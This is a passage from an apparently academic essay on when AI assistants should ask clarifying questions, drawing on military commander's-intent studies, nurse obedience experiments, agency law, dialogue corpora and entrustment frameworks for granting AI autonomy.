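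There is also a reason to want other researchers to repeat the advice experiments. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* reports that a Harvard Business School committee found research misconduct after an 18-month investigation, and that the school placed Gino on leave. Gino contested this in a lawsuit. The finding doesn't show that anything was wrong with the advice experiments. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of Gino's collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, but it publishes their answers without checking them.

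### What the commander would have wanted

Armies have thought harder than most employers about what a subordinate should do when instructions don't cover the situation. US Army orders include a *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can act sensibly if the plan fails. An officer who taught behavioral science at West Point reported in 2000 on how well commander's intent had worked in four battalions.

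Each battalion commander received a brigade order based on a real training scenario and had a week to write orders for four company commanders, who then took a week to write their own. The company commanders thought the exercise was practice in writing orders. The researcher then gave everyone two reports of how the imaginary battle had gone. In one, a company couldn't carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Before seeing what the company commanders chose, the battalion commanders said what they expected each of them to do.

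The 16 company commanders each made two decisions, one per report, for a total of 32. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these (53%) as matching their intent, but the researcher accepted only 11 (34%). In three of the six decisions the researcher rejected, the company commander had misread the available information and arrived at the right action by coincidence. In the other three, the action differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but the battalion commander accepted it because the reasoning seemed to be heading in the right direction.

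Company commanders who responded correctly referred to the intent statement and said they would coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who responded incorrectly generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some made tactical errors, a few wouldn't act without more information, and others kept to their assigned mission while a nearby event put the whole operation at risk.

The company commanders had served under the same battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and the length of service made no visible difference to how often they guessed correctly. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a difference. Still, an assistant who has worked with a manager for a long time may learn where the manager likes to eat without learning what the manager would do if that restaurant were closed.

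This study supports the critics only in part. Experienced people who had a written statement of purpose often inferred the wrong thing, so a record of what they did would be a poor standard for AI assistants. But many of the failures look like ordinary mistakes, and the study's design doesn't separate the effect of rank from the effect of skill. An officer who keeps to the assigned mission may be afraid of blame or may have learned to do the job that way.

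An incident from a separate training exercise shows the effect of rank more clearly. A brigade commander had written a long statement of intent, most of which told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied, with some irritation, that if that battalion got its part wrong, another unit wouldn't get through. The reply was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one, but getting it required a subordinate who was willing to annoy a superior.

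### Reading permission into a deadline

Freelancers have a more obvious reason to guess in their own favor. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied how freelancers decide whether a client will accept work done with AI. The researchers interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and put matching questions to 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI. Clients had often given them no clear instructions about it, so they took high volume, a short deadline and low pay as permission. One freelancer described a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by next Wednesday as "a clear green light for AI".

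The freelancers also took silence as consent. Nearly two thirds of them believed that clients could recognise AI work most of the time, so a client who said nothing presumably didn't mind. But clients rated their own confidence in recognising it at 3.11 on a five-point scale, barely above the middle, so some of the silent ones may not have noticed.

The freelancers were mostly right about whether clients would allow AI. About 81% of clients encouraged some use of it, and clients were, if anything, more willing to allow it than freelancers supposed (78% against 66%, a difference that could be due to chance). But the freelancers misjudged the details. Clients considered coming up with ideas a major task, while many freelancers thought it minor if they used AI only for early brainstorming. Freelancers also considered drafting emails minor, while clients thought it depended on whether the email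 was for a customer. And 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose their use of AI unprompted, but fewer than 9% of freelancers said they would.

Freelancers avoided asking partly for financial reasons. They worried about falling behind, or about losing work to people overseas who charged half as much. If a client said no, they would lose a tool that let them take on more jobs. One said it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" because the advantages were so much greater than the risks. An assistant who reasons this way has a motive for not asking that is unrelated to the client's interests.

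Hwang and colleagues showed 100 new freelancers the clients' own AI policies and asked what each one allowed. The freelancers tended to think that policies banning AI or limiting it to minor tasks allowed more than the client intended, and that policies encouraging AI allowed less. Self-interest alone doesn't explain these errors, because it would have led the freelancers to overestimate what every policy allowed. They planned to do what they thought the policies allowed, and those who had worked under such policies before interpreted them better. The clients had also written policies that were hard to interpret, with phrases like "using AI with common sense" and bans on AI that still permitted it for drafting.

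The study raises another problem with using human records as a standard. If nearly four in five freelancers use AI and few say so unprompted, recent records of their work probably include questions and guesses that an AI helped to write.

### An order over the telephone

The best-known evidence about deferring is an experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, all of them strangers to him. He first had each nurse look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, an invented drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Then he told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

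Twenty-one of the 22 nurses started to obey a telephone order to give a patient a drug, even though hospital rules didn't allow them to give medication on a telephone order and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. A hidden observer stopped them before any of the pills, which were made of sugar, reached the patient.

The researchers interviewed the 21 nurses afterwards and found that about half hadn't noticed the dose was too high. These nurses weren't deferring to a choice they disagreed with, because they had never formed a different view. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, which is an inference about what the doctor knew. Either way, the patient would have received a double dose. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse stuck to the rules and refused.

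Rank and Jacobson tried something similar in 1977, with a very different result.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | A doctor the nurse had never met | A caller using the name of a doctor the nurse knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium, which the nurse knew |
| Help from colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | The nurse could consult freely |
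| Nurses who moved to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide, but nobody can say which of the three changes produced it. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise an overdose without reading the label. Being able to consult a colleague may matter even more, because the nurse can ask a question without going to the doctor, who might be annoyed. Knowing the doctor could increase or reduce compliance, since a familiar doctor's order is easier to trust but perhaps also easier to query.

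More recent simulations fall between these two results. In 2020, Delaloye and colleagues had an actor play a senior physician and give a wrong drug order to 48 teams practising the resuscitation of a child. Exactly half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members didn't challenge one another. In a 2022 simulation, Violato and colleagues had an actor play a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of the 59 students, 38 directly challenged the actor.

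For the critics, this is better evidence than the research on asking, because the harm is clear. The nurses had good grounds to refuse but went ahead anyway, on a ward where refusing caused them trouble. However, Hofling's team didn't vary any conditions, so the experiment can't show that rank was the cause. Routine may have been enough, since one more call doesn't stand out on a ward where doctors phone in orders every night.

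Asking professionals what they would do doesn't solve the problem. Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would refuse. Most were students, they worked in another hospital, and they had no hurried caller on the phone, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who had set a standard from their answers would have been badly wrong about what nurses did on the ward.

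Pressure can also affect what people write down. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* (2024) found that nurses carrying out doctors' orders worried most about the legal threat and the effect on their standing if they made a mistake. They normally double-checked orders, often in pairs, but sometimes fell back on routine on busy wards. They kept careful notes to protect themselves in court. When they had carried out an order incorrectly, they tended to conceal the error and write notes that supported the claim that they had done everything. An answer key drawn from such notes would also be wrong, which is a problem for people who want to use records only as a source of facts.

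### A good professional instead of an average one

Defenders of human standards can reply that the target should be a good professional, such as the 16 nurses in 1977 who didn't prepare the overdose, rather than the average person in these studies. "Good" is vague, but courts have had to make parts of it precise to settle disputes over what people did on others' behalf.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A Restatement is a summary of legal rules that American courts often consult. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. The belief must rest on the principal's *manifestations*, meaning what the principal has said or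 done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a text for law students, divides this into two checks, whether the belief is reasonable and whether it comes from the principal's manifestations.

A principal can't list every permitted act in advance, so the agent's authority also covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands" them. Open Casebook gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. They obviously don't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, and the request obviously doesn't authorise them to set up a laboratory for developing new brakes. Whether they may order the parts takes some thought.

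By this standard, an assistant who has booked Carlo's eight times may book it again when the manager writes "the usual place", even if the manager had somewhere new in mind and forgot to say so. The assistant may not do so if the manager said last month never to book Carlo's again. Paying a small deposit is probably within the assistant's authority, while hiring a string quartet isn't. Authority depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe at the time, so a sensible guess is authorized even if it turns out wrong, though a lucky wild guess may not be.

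Applying the law also requires deciding who the principal is, which changes how Hofling's experiment looks. The nurses worked for the hospital, whose written rules prohibited telephone orders, so a nurse who obeyed the doctor disobeyed the employer. But if the hospital had let doctors phone in orders for years, a nurse could argue that this was a manifestation too. The freelancers' case is also arguable. A short deadline communicates that the client wants speed, but whether a freelancer can reasonably infer permission to use AI depends on what people in that line of work take for granted, and Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers and clients make different assumptions.

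Authority is a minimum standard that helps decide whether the manager has to honour the booking, but an assistant can act within it and still do a poor job. The Restatement's separate duty for quality requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Deciding what is normal depends on records of what people usually do, so the standard is low on a ward where nearly everyone accepts telephone orders.

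Legal scholars have started to apply these ideas to AI. Noam Kolt uses agency law to describe what can go wrong with AI agents, including unequal information and too much discretion, but doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on them. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, and that the law should therefore rely on objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible. A court could then ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same message and calendar, instead of having to decide whether an AI "reasonably believes" anything.

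OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, comes closer to everyday work. The first version, from 2024, suggested thinking of the assistant as a talented, high-integrity employee. The 2025 versions told the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. The model should usually attempt the task, state its important assumptions and give the user a chance to correct them. It should ask first when a mistake would be too serious or the request is exceptionally unclear. A message such as "Booked Carlo's for four at 7:30, tell me if that's wrong" fits this guidance well.

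This is roughly the calculation p × L > c without the numbers. It doesn't specify how often to ask, and a developer could follow it without looking at human records. But someone still has to judge what is "too costly" or "exceptionally unclear", and the natural way to teach that judgement is with examples of people who had it.

### Picking the good professionals

Someone then has to decide whose work is exemplary, and the obvious measures reintroduce the old pressures. Supervisors' ratings are the easiest to collect, but of the 17 decisions the battalion commanders approved, more than a third were lucky or substantially different from what they had asked for. Doctors who resent a refusal would presumably rate Hofling's nurses above Rank and Jacobson's. Supervisors' ratings of how much independence a trainee is ready for could have the same problem.

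Reputation isn't much safer. Dabbish and Baker used it to choose the administrative assistants they studied, which is probably better than picking them at random. But Kennedy and colleagues found that trainees worry about their credibility when they ask for help, so some people with excellent reputations may have got them partly by not asking.

One could pick people who follow the written rules as the standard. This would have worked in Hofling's hospital, where the rules prohibited nearly everything the caller wanted. In the battalions, it would have favored some of the officers who stuck to procedure when it no longer fit the situation. If a rule only tells a freelancer to use common sense, we can't say whether they followed it.

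Results are harder to dispute, at least when they are visible, but they also depend partly on luck. The three company commanders, for example, misread the battle and still chose the right action. Luck evens out over hundreds of similar cases, but few assistants have handled hundreds of client dinners for the same manager.

A developer with a reliable measure of good work may not need exemplary people, because it can train an AI on the measure directly, as Dai and colleagues did with their shopping model. Records of good professionals would then mostly supply ideas the developer might not have thought of, such as checking with the neighbouring unit before acting. Without such a measure, the choice of exemplary records comes down to somebody's opinion, and it matters whose, because a client and a freelancer could look at the same job and disagree about whether the freelancer had needed to mention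 the AI.

The battalion study has one good method for getting a principal's opinion before the assistant's work can influence it. The commanders said what they wanted before they saw their subordinates' choices. They were still lenient, but the researcher could tell because their original answers were on file. The researcher suggested using the same method for training. The commander and each subordinate would reason aloud on video about the same report, then watch the recordings together to find where they differed.

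A manager could do something similar by going through a month of old messages and marking which ones called for a question, without first looking at what the assistant did. The marks would reflect only that manager's standard, and a manager who dislikes questions would mark very few messages.

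## Do the records contain a consistent rule?

Suppose two equally good assistants receive the message about the client dinner and have the same calendar. One asks which restaurant the manager means, and the other books Carlo's. A developer who has only one assistant's messages will mark an AI wrong for doing what the other assistant did.

Having an AI copy human assistants' decisions about when to ask makes sense only if most competent people would decide roughly the same way in the same position. Ordinary records can't show whether they would, because they contain only one person's choice at each point.

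### How often people ask

If people shared a rule, it might show up in how often they ask for clarification. In *Speaking through a noisy channel*, Schlangen and Fernández collected three rates from recorded speech: 4% of utterances in British conversation, 4.6% of utterances in English task dialogues, and 5.8% of turns in German task dialogues (Rodríguez, 2004).

Typed games give different figures. In CoDraw, a "teller" describes a clip-art picture to a "drawer", who tries to recreate it. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, found 8,807 requests to clarify an instruction across nearly 10,000 games, or 11.4% of the drawers' messages. In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, an "architect" who can see a target structure tells a "builder" which coloured blocks to place. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity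 and clarification requests*, found that such requests made up 3.1% of utterances in 100 of these games.

Much of this variation comes from how researchers count. The CoDraw figure covers only the drawer's messages. Because the players take turns, it amounts to roughly 6% of all messages, close to the German rate. Madge and colleagues put questions such as "like that?" in a separate category, which makes up another 3.7%. Their 182 clarification questions would also be 5.4% of the 3,343 utterances they list for these games, not 3.1%. Two other teams classed 26% and 19% of the Minecraft builders' messages as clarification questions. In the spoken dialogues, listeners also ask about words they misheard, which can't happen in a typed game.

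A developer who wants an AI to ask as often as people do would therefore have to choose a definition first. In Minecraft, that choice could change the target from 3% to 26%.

### Habits and gaps

An average rate can also hide large differences between players. In CoDraw, 59% of games contain no clarification request, and drawers in the other games ask in 24% of their messages. If every message had the same 11% chance of being a question, only about 40% of games would have none. Either some drawers ask more readily or some tellers write worse instructions. The dataset doesn't identify the players, so nobody can check directly.

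One result suggests that drawers' own habits affect whether they ask questions. Madureira and Schlangen trained a model to predict whether the drawer would ask a question next. Its average precision was 0.40, compared with about 0.12 for random guessing. Hiding the drawer's earlier messages lowered the score by 0.09, while hiding the teller's latest instruction lowered it by only 0.05. Hiding the teller's earlier messages made almost no difference.

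People also respond to gaps in instructions. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) used keywords to sort the tellers' opening instructions by whether they gave an object's size and location. Drawers replied with a question to 7.6% of the instructions that gave both, and to 23% of the 2,274 that left out the size. Only 27% of the questions in the second group were about size, so drawers asked for the missing size in only about 6% of these cases. When the location was missing, they asked for it about 24% of the time. The other drawers may have guessed, or hoped that the teller would mention the missing detail later.

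Schlangen and Fernández found a clearer pattern by creating the gaps themselves. One person dictated numbers and sentences to another over a headset, while a program replaced about a tenth of the speech with noise. Listeners let 71% of the noise bursts pass without asking for clarification. They asked 14% of the time when less than a tenth of an utterance was missing, and 70% of the time when two thirds was. They queried 30% of the gaps in the text they had to write down, but only 1% of the gaps in other remarks.

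As a group, people ask more questions when more information is missing and when that information matters. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar tendency with imagined scenarios. But a group can have this tendency even if its members rarely agree on a particular case.

### Three overhearers and ninety moments

To measure agreement, researchers have to put several people in the same situation. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, did this in a pilot study with 90 moments from CoDraw. The original drawer had asked for clarification at half of them. Three annotators saw the unfinished picture, the available clip art and up to three turns of the conversation. They chose which pieces to add, move or change, and could type a question if they needed to.

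The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which does a similar job to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two people. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is how often two people's judgements of the same moment differ, and Dₑ is how often they would differ by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If people asked half the time overall, two judgements would differ by chance in 50% of cases, and an alpha of 0.10 would mean that they differed in 45%.

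The three annotators reached an alpha of 0.10, which is very little agreement. Counting the original drawer as a fourth annotator lowered it to 0.02. But the annotators asked at very different rates, from 36% of the moments to 85%, which limits how high alpha could be. Even if all three had ranked the 90 moments in the same order, from clearest to least clear, and differed only in how unclear a moment had to be before they asked, their alpha would have been no higher than about 0.35.

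So the low figure partly reflects differences in how willing the annotators were to ask, and it may understate how much they agreed about which instructions were unclear. If people broadly agree on which instructions are less clear, an AI could learn that ranking from them and calculate how unclear an instruction should be before it asks.

The pilot also compared the annotators with trained models, using the original drawers' decisions as the correct answers. The annotators averaged an F1 score of 0.51, where F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. The best trained model result, reported in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024), was 0.41.

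The annotators' slightly higher scores can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because the original drawer had asked a question at half of the pilot's moments but at only about 11% of the moments in the models' test. Always asking would have scored 0.67 in the pilot and about 0.20 in the models' test. Three people asking at random, as often as the annotators did, would have averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 in the pilot. The annotators therefore predicted the drawers' decisions no better than chance, while the models had learned something, perhaps partly the habits of individual drawers.

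Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators were overhearers. The original drawer had played from the start and might have learned how this teller described things. The annotators saw only a few messages, and asking a question gave them no new information because they never received an answer. Madureira and Schlangen argue that this problem affects most research on dialogue. Overhearers label the records, models are trained to continue conversations they took no part in, and more overhearers judge the results.

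But the annotators also disagreed with each other, even though they all had the same information. They may have filled in the missing context differently, but three people and 90 moments are too few to tell.

### What someone could ask and what someone needs to ask

Madureira and Schlangen distinguish the *clarification potential* of an utterance, which is everything that people could ask about it, from a *clarification need*, which is what a particular person finds worth asking. This distinction makes the disagreement less surprising. The potential of "Book the usual place" includes questions about the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. A temp may need to ask about all three, while an assistant who has booked eight dinners there may not need to ask anything. A record shows what one person chose to ask and leaves out other reasonable questions.

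People may agree quite well on whether a request is ambiguous. Two researchers on *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) separately judged whether 80 queries to a search-based system were ambiguous, and disagreed on only four (kappa 0.875). Each then wrote questions for the same 20 ambiguous queries, and the two sets matched on what was ambiguous and what the options were. They were judging their own dataset, which probably raised their agreement, and they weren't asked whether the ambiguity was worth a question.

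Records also seem more regular about what people ask than about when they ask. In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, the best model predicted when a drawer would ask with an average precision of 0.42, compared with 0.11 for guessing. When the drawer did ask, the best model predicted which pieces of clip art the question was about with an average precision of 0.75, compared with about 0.15 for guessing. This favours using records as answer keys over using them to decide when an AI should ask.

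### Guessing first and rebuilding later

Minecraft builders seldom asked about ambiguous references, even though these seem to call for a question. Madge and colleagues combined two sets of labels for the same 100 games, one marking ambiguous references and the other marking questions. They found 16 phrases, such as "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing in the game world. The builders didn't ask a relevant question about any of them. They were more likely to ask about the task, for example what colour the blocks should be or how to orient them.

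Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar in their kitchen and sledgehammer scenarios. People rated themselves less likely to ask *which* object someone meant than to ask *how* or *when* to do something.

When Madge and colleagues gave the same conversations to language models, the best one, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous phrases. The researchers conclude that models ask more than people about ambiguous references and less about the task. The finding about references is hard to interpret, because the prompt told the models that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, and the builders had no such order. The models also asked sensible questions about colour and orientation in several of the cases where the builders did. Unlike the builders, they did not ask "like that?" or interrupt to check whether a pattern was about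 to repeat.

In one exchange, the architect told the builder to do "the same thing on the other side". The builder guessed what this meant instead of asking, and started placing blocks. The architect then wrote "that but on the other side", and the builder had to make extensive changes before the architect was satisfied. Given the conversation up to the first instruction, a model generated a question about whether to mirror the blocks across a plane specified by coordinates. A clear answer could have prevented the rebuilding, but nobody put the question to the architect, and the coordinates might have been more confusing than the builder's mistake.

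The builder's guess wasn't necessarily a bad decision either. Moving blocks is easy, and a half-finished structure shows the architect how the builder has understood the instruction. Building something and asking "like that?" can be quicker than describing the alternatives. CoDraw also lets players undo their mistakes and lets the teller look at the drawer's picture once during the game, which probably encourages drawers to guess. Records from these games are therefore likely to make guessing look safer than it is in a task like arranging a client dinner, where the manager may not see the mistake until the guests have arrived.

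### Asking when a person would have asked

Even a consistent person would be a questionable standard for an AI that was unsure about different things. Testoni and Fernández measured how unsure a small drawing model was at each point in the CoDraw dialogues, and used this to try to predict when the human drawers had asked clarifying questions. Their predictions had an average precision of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for a random baseline.

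They then let the model ask about the size of objects at different moments and gave it correct answers. The picture score runs from 0 to 5.

| When the model asked about size | Sizes correct | Picture score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| When the human drawer had asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| When a second model, trained on human questions, predicted one | 80.1% | 3.34 |
| When it was very unsure itself | 82.4% | 3.36 |
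| When it was even slightly unsure itself | 87.3% | 3.40 |

The human drawers didn't often ask about size, which partly explains the poor result in the second row. But the number of questions doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the version that asked only when very unsure averaged about one question per game, while the version that followed the second model asked up to 1.5 per game and still got fewer sizes right. Following the second model was hardly better than asking the same number of questions at random moments.

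The drawing model was small and knew far less than a person, so it needed help at different points. A current model would have fewer gaps, but it would still know different things from a human assistant. For example, it might have read every message in the manager's account but never seen the inside of Carlo's.

### Scoring without a single right answer

Supporters of human standards could accept all this and score an AI against a set of acceptable questions, instead of treating one person's choice as correct. Madureira and Schlangen suggest showing annotators several possible questions for the same moment and asking them which are acceptable. The original player's question should usually pass, but others may too.

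*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) scored models in two ways on 500 examples because its annotators seldom agreed on the single best question. One method gave credit for any question that either annotator had called best, and the other for any question that both had called valid.

An acceptable set depends on the judgment of the people who compile it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that AmbigQA, an existing collection of ambiguous questions, left out some valid readings and included others that the wording didn't support. Acceptable sets also work better for judging what to ask than whether to ask. In the CoDraw pilot, one annotator asked at 85% of the moments and another stayed silent at 64%. The two therefore disagreed at about half of the moments or more, and an AI can't fail at those moments if both choices count as acceptable.

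Another option is to pool many people's choices. De Kok, Ozkan and colleagues (2010) combined several listeners' responses to a speaker from parallel interactions, because one listener may stay silent where another would have responded. A developer could do the same for clarification requests, penalising an AI heavily for not asking where nine people out of ten would ask, and hardly at all where five would. This would be fairer than using one person's choice, but an even split could mean either that the decision doesn't matter or that it matters a great deal and half the people get it wrong.

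Scoring outcomes avoids the need for agreement. In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, Madureira and Schlangen recommend judging an AI's questions by how well they serve the game, as well as by how closely they resemble human questions. Testoni and Fernández's picture scores are an example.

Researchers can easily choose the wrong outcome, though. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents with incomplete instructions, estimates what would have happened if someone had answered the agent's question. It credits any run that includes a clarification request with the average result of three runs in which the same model had the full instruction. An agent that asks about a trivial detail therefore gets the same credit as one that asks about the detail that mattered, and there is no penalty for asking.

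User approval is also a poor measure. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 60% of wrong answers unchanged when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% for other errors. A developer who scored the assistant by acceptance would reward mistakes that the assistant's questions had made users less likely to notice.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

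A better experiment would put perhaps a hundred people in the assistant's position, each handling the same fifty or so requests. They would have to be participants who can ask questions, get answers and then finish the job. Conversations diverge as soon as one person asks something, so each request would have to start a new conversation with the same background material. A trained actor or a simulated manager could play the principal and give everyone the same answer to the same question.

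Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest, but their participants only chose or rated a response, and nothing happened afterwards. The researchers also didn't vary what people risked by asking, such as looking incompetent to a superior.

Each participant should see some requests twice, several weeks apart and with the details changed. If someone asks for clarification the first time and guesses the second, their choice was partly chance, and an AI has no reason to copy it. If each person is consistent but different people choose differently, the records contain many personal rules, and a developer has to choose whose to use. Participants should also rate how unclear each request is. If their ratings agree but their decisions to ask don't, they differ only in how readily they ask.

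To find out which questions are worth asking, the researchers would have to require participants to ask a question on some randomly chosen requests, forbid it on others, and compare the finished work and the time it took. Even complete agreement among participants about when to ask could reflect only a shared habit. Their choices would be a good guide to when an AI should ask only if asking helped most on the requests where most people choose to ask.

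## Does the standard change with the working relationship? Apprenticeship and tutoring

A manager could give the client dinner to an assistant, to a trainee who is learning to run events, or to a student as a planning exercise. The assistant succeeds if four people have a good meal on Thursday. The trainee should manage that too, and should need less help with the next dinner. The student succeeds by learning how to choose a restaurant, even if they never book a table.

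Asking a question, or staying silent, can be right in one working relationship and wrong in another, so even a rule that every good assistant followed might be a bad rule for a tutor. In medicine, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes oversight that protects the quality of care from the supervision of doctors in training, which must also build their skills and prepare them to work independently.

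### Trusting a trainee with one task at a time

Hospitals constantly have to decide how much of a job to give a trainee who can't yet do all of it. According to Schumann and Peters (2024), Olle ten Cate introduced a now widespread way to decide this in 2005. It divides medical work into *entrustable professional activities* (EPAs), which a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. One example is managing patients with common acute illnesses.

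*Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* explains that competencies describe a person, while EPAs describe the work. The difference matters because, as ten Cate points out in *Entrustment as Assessment*, scores for broad qualities such as professionalism are hard to give, and supervisors often can't tell from them whether the trainee can work alone.

The usual scale has five levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the client dinner.

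| Level | Medical trainee | AI assistant booking dinners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes only | Reads the messages about dinners |
| 2 | Does the work under direct, active supervision | Drafts each booking for the manager to check |
| 3 | Does the work with a supervisor quickly available on request | Books, and asks when it needs help |
| 4 | Does the work with supervision from a distance or afterwards | Books, and reports afterwards |
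| 5 | Supervises more junior colleagues | Checks other assistants' bookings |

Supervisors often decide on the spot how closely to supervise. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervising physician could sit in, or wait for the student's summary and judge from that. The physician might decide differently about the same student if the patient were a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain.

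Supervisors consider more than skill when deciding how much freedom to give a trainee. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, also lists whether trainees report results honestly, admit mistakes and know when to seek help. Asking at the right moment should therefore earn a trainee more freedom, although the trainees who hold back questions to protect their credibility evidently don't expect it to.

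The decision to entrust a task also depends on the supervisor. *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) lists the supervisor's general willingness to trust people as an influence, along with the setting, the difficulty of the task and the relationship. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* describes a range from micromanagers, who hand over very little, to minimalists, who leave trainees almost alone. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task. A developer who wanted to copy supervisors' decisions would again have to choose which supervisors to copy.

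### Surgeons' ratings of their trainees

Surgery has unusually detailed records of these decisions. After an operation, the supervising surgeon and the trainee can each use a phone app called SIMPL to rate how much freedom the trainee had and how well they performed. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, analysed 1,694 evaluations of fifth-year trainees at 95 US programmes between 2015 and 2025. The evaluations covered five types of operation on the stomach and the area around it.

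The app's autonomy scale has four levels: "show and tell", active help, passive help and supervision only. Dann and colleagues counted the last two as meaningful autonomy, and counted trainees as competent if they were rated "practice ready" or "exceptional".

| Operation | Autonomous, according to the surgeon | Competent, according to the surgeon | Competent, according to the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
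| Sleeve gastrectomy | 60.4% | 48.6% | 33.8% |
| Gastric fundoplication | 55.3% | 47.4% | 19.4% |
| Hiatal hernia repair | 35.7% | 30.4% | 16.2% |
| Gastric bypass | 35.1% | 27.1% | 11.4% |
| Heller myotomy | 26.4% | 17.4% | 0% |

Overall, the surgeons reported autonomy in 46.2% of evaluations and competence in 35.8%. For all five operations, they gave trainees freedom more often than they considered them ready to practise. That would make sense if the freedom is partly for teaching, with an expert in the room to take over, though the two scales may have different cut-offs. A manager who only wants a table booked doesn't have that teaching reason to give an assistant more freedom than it has shown it can handle.

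The ratings support judging trainees one task at a time. Sleeve gastrectomy and gastric bypass are both weight-loss operations on the stomach, but surgeons gave trainees meaningful autonomy in 60% of sleeve gastrectomies and 35% of gastric bypasses. Differences between programmes also accounted for 27 to 33% of the variation in competence and autonomy ratings. Some programmes may train people better, and some may have surgeons who grant autonomy more readily. The complexity of the case made no clear difference, which is surprising if supervisors adjust to risk as the physician in the cough example might.

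These records are weaker evidence that freedom grows with a track record. Half of the trainees had at most two evaluations, too few to track how individuals improve. Using the app was voluntary, and people chose which operations to rate. The autonomy rating also records how much help the surgeon gave rather than how much the trainee needed. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* contrasts scales of this kind with ones that rate what a trainee could be allowed to do in future. An occupational therapy scale described in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* is of the second kind, since supervisors report how they would assign a similar task to the same trainee again.

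### A promotion rule for an AI assistant

Under an entrustment standard, how often an assistant should ask would depend on its record rather than a fixed rate. A new assistant would defer on nearly everything, then defer less on each kind of task as it proved reliable at it. It might book dinners without asking while still showing the manager every email to a client. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues propose using entrustment to guide the use of AI in training health professionals. As *AI-PACE* (2026) summarises their proposal, people would assess an AI tool's ability, integrity and benevolence in parallel with how they assess trainees.

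Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into a rule. Their company, Pheo, has designed a system in which an AI starts by observing, then drafts work for review, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It holds a separate level for each skill. The system divides the AI's work on a skill into equal batches and calculates a correction rate for each:

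correction rate = outputs a person had to correct / outputs in the batch

Once the AI is past the observing stage, it moves up if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person approves. Where the system has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must also pass it. The AI moves down automatically if its correction rate rises too far or the work becomes too unlike what it has done before.

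Suppose the manager corrects 6 of the assistant's first 20 bookings and only 1 of its fourth 20. The rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, so with a limit of 10% the manager could promote the assistant. But under the rule as written, an assistant that made no mistakes from the start could never be promoted, because its rate could not fall. Dropping the requirement for improvement when the rate is already low would be a simple fix.

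A more serious problem, Weber and Taneja point out, is that the correction rate also falls when the reviewer stops checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer with occasional planted checks. Their small pilot used a language model to score the quality of the system's answers before and after changes to how the system produced them, and did not test the promotion rule.

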